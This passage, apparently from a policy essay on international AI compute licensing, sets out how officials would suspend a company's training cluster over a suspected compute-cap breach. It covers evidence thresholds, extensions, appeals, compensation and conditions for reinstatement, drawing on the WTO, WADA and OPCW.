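Three officials from the secretariat decide on a suspension, and at least two must agree. None may come from the home state, its allies or its rivals. They give written reasons to the company and the board, and order the company to shut down the cluster used for the run, keep all records and make no copies of the model. Customers can keep using the company's other models on other machines. The order has to cover the whole cluster because power meters cannot show whether chips are training a model or running one. It should exempt the engineers who must explain or fix the problem, including foreign engineers, whom Lutnick's order initially shut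 out.

The suspension gives the company an incentive to cooperate. If the company ignores the order, it commits a second breach that the home state would find harder to plausibly dispute. This breach is much easier to prove than the first because a power meter can show whether the cluster is still running, while it is hard to determine whether the run exceeded the cap.

The evaluators then spend the 14 days checking how many of the 0.4 × 10²⁷ operations claimed as safety testing really were. As before, suppose that better measurements cut the standard error to 0.05 × 10²⁷. If the licence exempts testing, a breach is more likely than not if they confirm less than 0.3 × 10²⁷ as testing, and at least 95% likely if they confirm less than about 0.22 × 10²⁷.

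| Situation on day 14 | Chance of a breach | What happens to the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators confirm less than 0.22 × 10²⁷ as testing | Above 95% | It continues until the board rules, within 60 days |
| They confirm between 0.22 and 0.30 × 10²⁷ | 50% to 95% | They get one more period of 14 days |
| They confirm more than 0.30 × 10²⁷ | Below 50% | It ends |
| The company or home state has kept them out | Unclear | It continues until they have had 14 days of access |
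| The secretariat has not finished its own work | Unclear | It lapses |

The last two rows make whoever causes a delay bear its consequences. Without the fourth, a home state could end any suspension by denying inspectors entry for two weeks. Without the fifth, the secretariat could keep a company suspended by working slowly. A panel of judges should approve each extension, so that the officials who ordered the suspension do not review their own decision. Neither the officials nor a rival government should be able to start a second suspension on the same evidence.

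When deciding whether to extend or lift the suspension, the officials should accept the company's reading of "training" if the licence's wording reasonably allows it, rather than try to settle the meaning in a fortnight. In return, the company could train only within its remaining 0.1 × 10²⁷ operations, and could not release or transfer the model until the board had ruled on the wording. If engineers had used test results to retrain the model, those tests would still count as training and could justify extending the suspension.

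#### Appeals and compensation

After a finding of noncompliance, an appeal should delay only irreversible penalties, such as revoking the license or destroying a model. The suspension would stay in force during the appeal, which the judges would have to decide by a fixed date. If they missed that date, the finding would become final, so the licensee's home state could not stall the appeal by blocking the appointment of judges, as the United States did at the WTO.

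The licensing body should also compensate licensees it wrongly suspends. If ten compliant licensees each came under suspicion once a year, the three officials would wrongly suspend about one of them, which would lose roughly 15 days of its cluster's time. Averaged over the ten, the loss is a day and a half each, or 0.4% of a year's computing, and a small addition to the licence fee could cover it. The compensation should come from a separate fund, because officials who had to pay it from their own budget would hesitate to suspend anyone.

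A licensee should not receive compensation merely because the board failed to reach nine votes, since in the model above one guilty licensee in ten also escapes a finding. The judges would award compensation only if they decided the licensee had probably complied or the officials had lacked good grounds, and would award less if the licensee's poor records had caused the confusion.

#### Conditions for return

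If the board finds a breach, it should list the conditions for reinstatement in the same decision. In the test case, the company might have to seal the oversized model under the secretariat's control, admit resident evaluators and install the better meters. The secretariat can check each of these without judging whether the company is remorseful. WADA ran into that difficulty over Russia's admission of guilt.

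Once the secretariat certified that the company had met the conditions, the licence would return unless the board voted within ten days to refuse. Requiring a fresh vote to readmit the company would let the rivals keep it out for reasons unrelated to the breach. Governments might also readmit a friend too early, as the OPCW arguably did with Syria, so the board should have no power to waive a condition after the finding. The judges could still drop a condition that had become impossible to meet.
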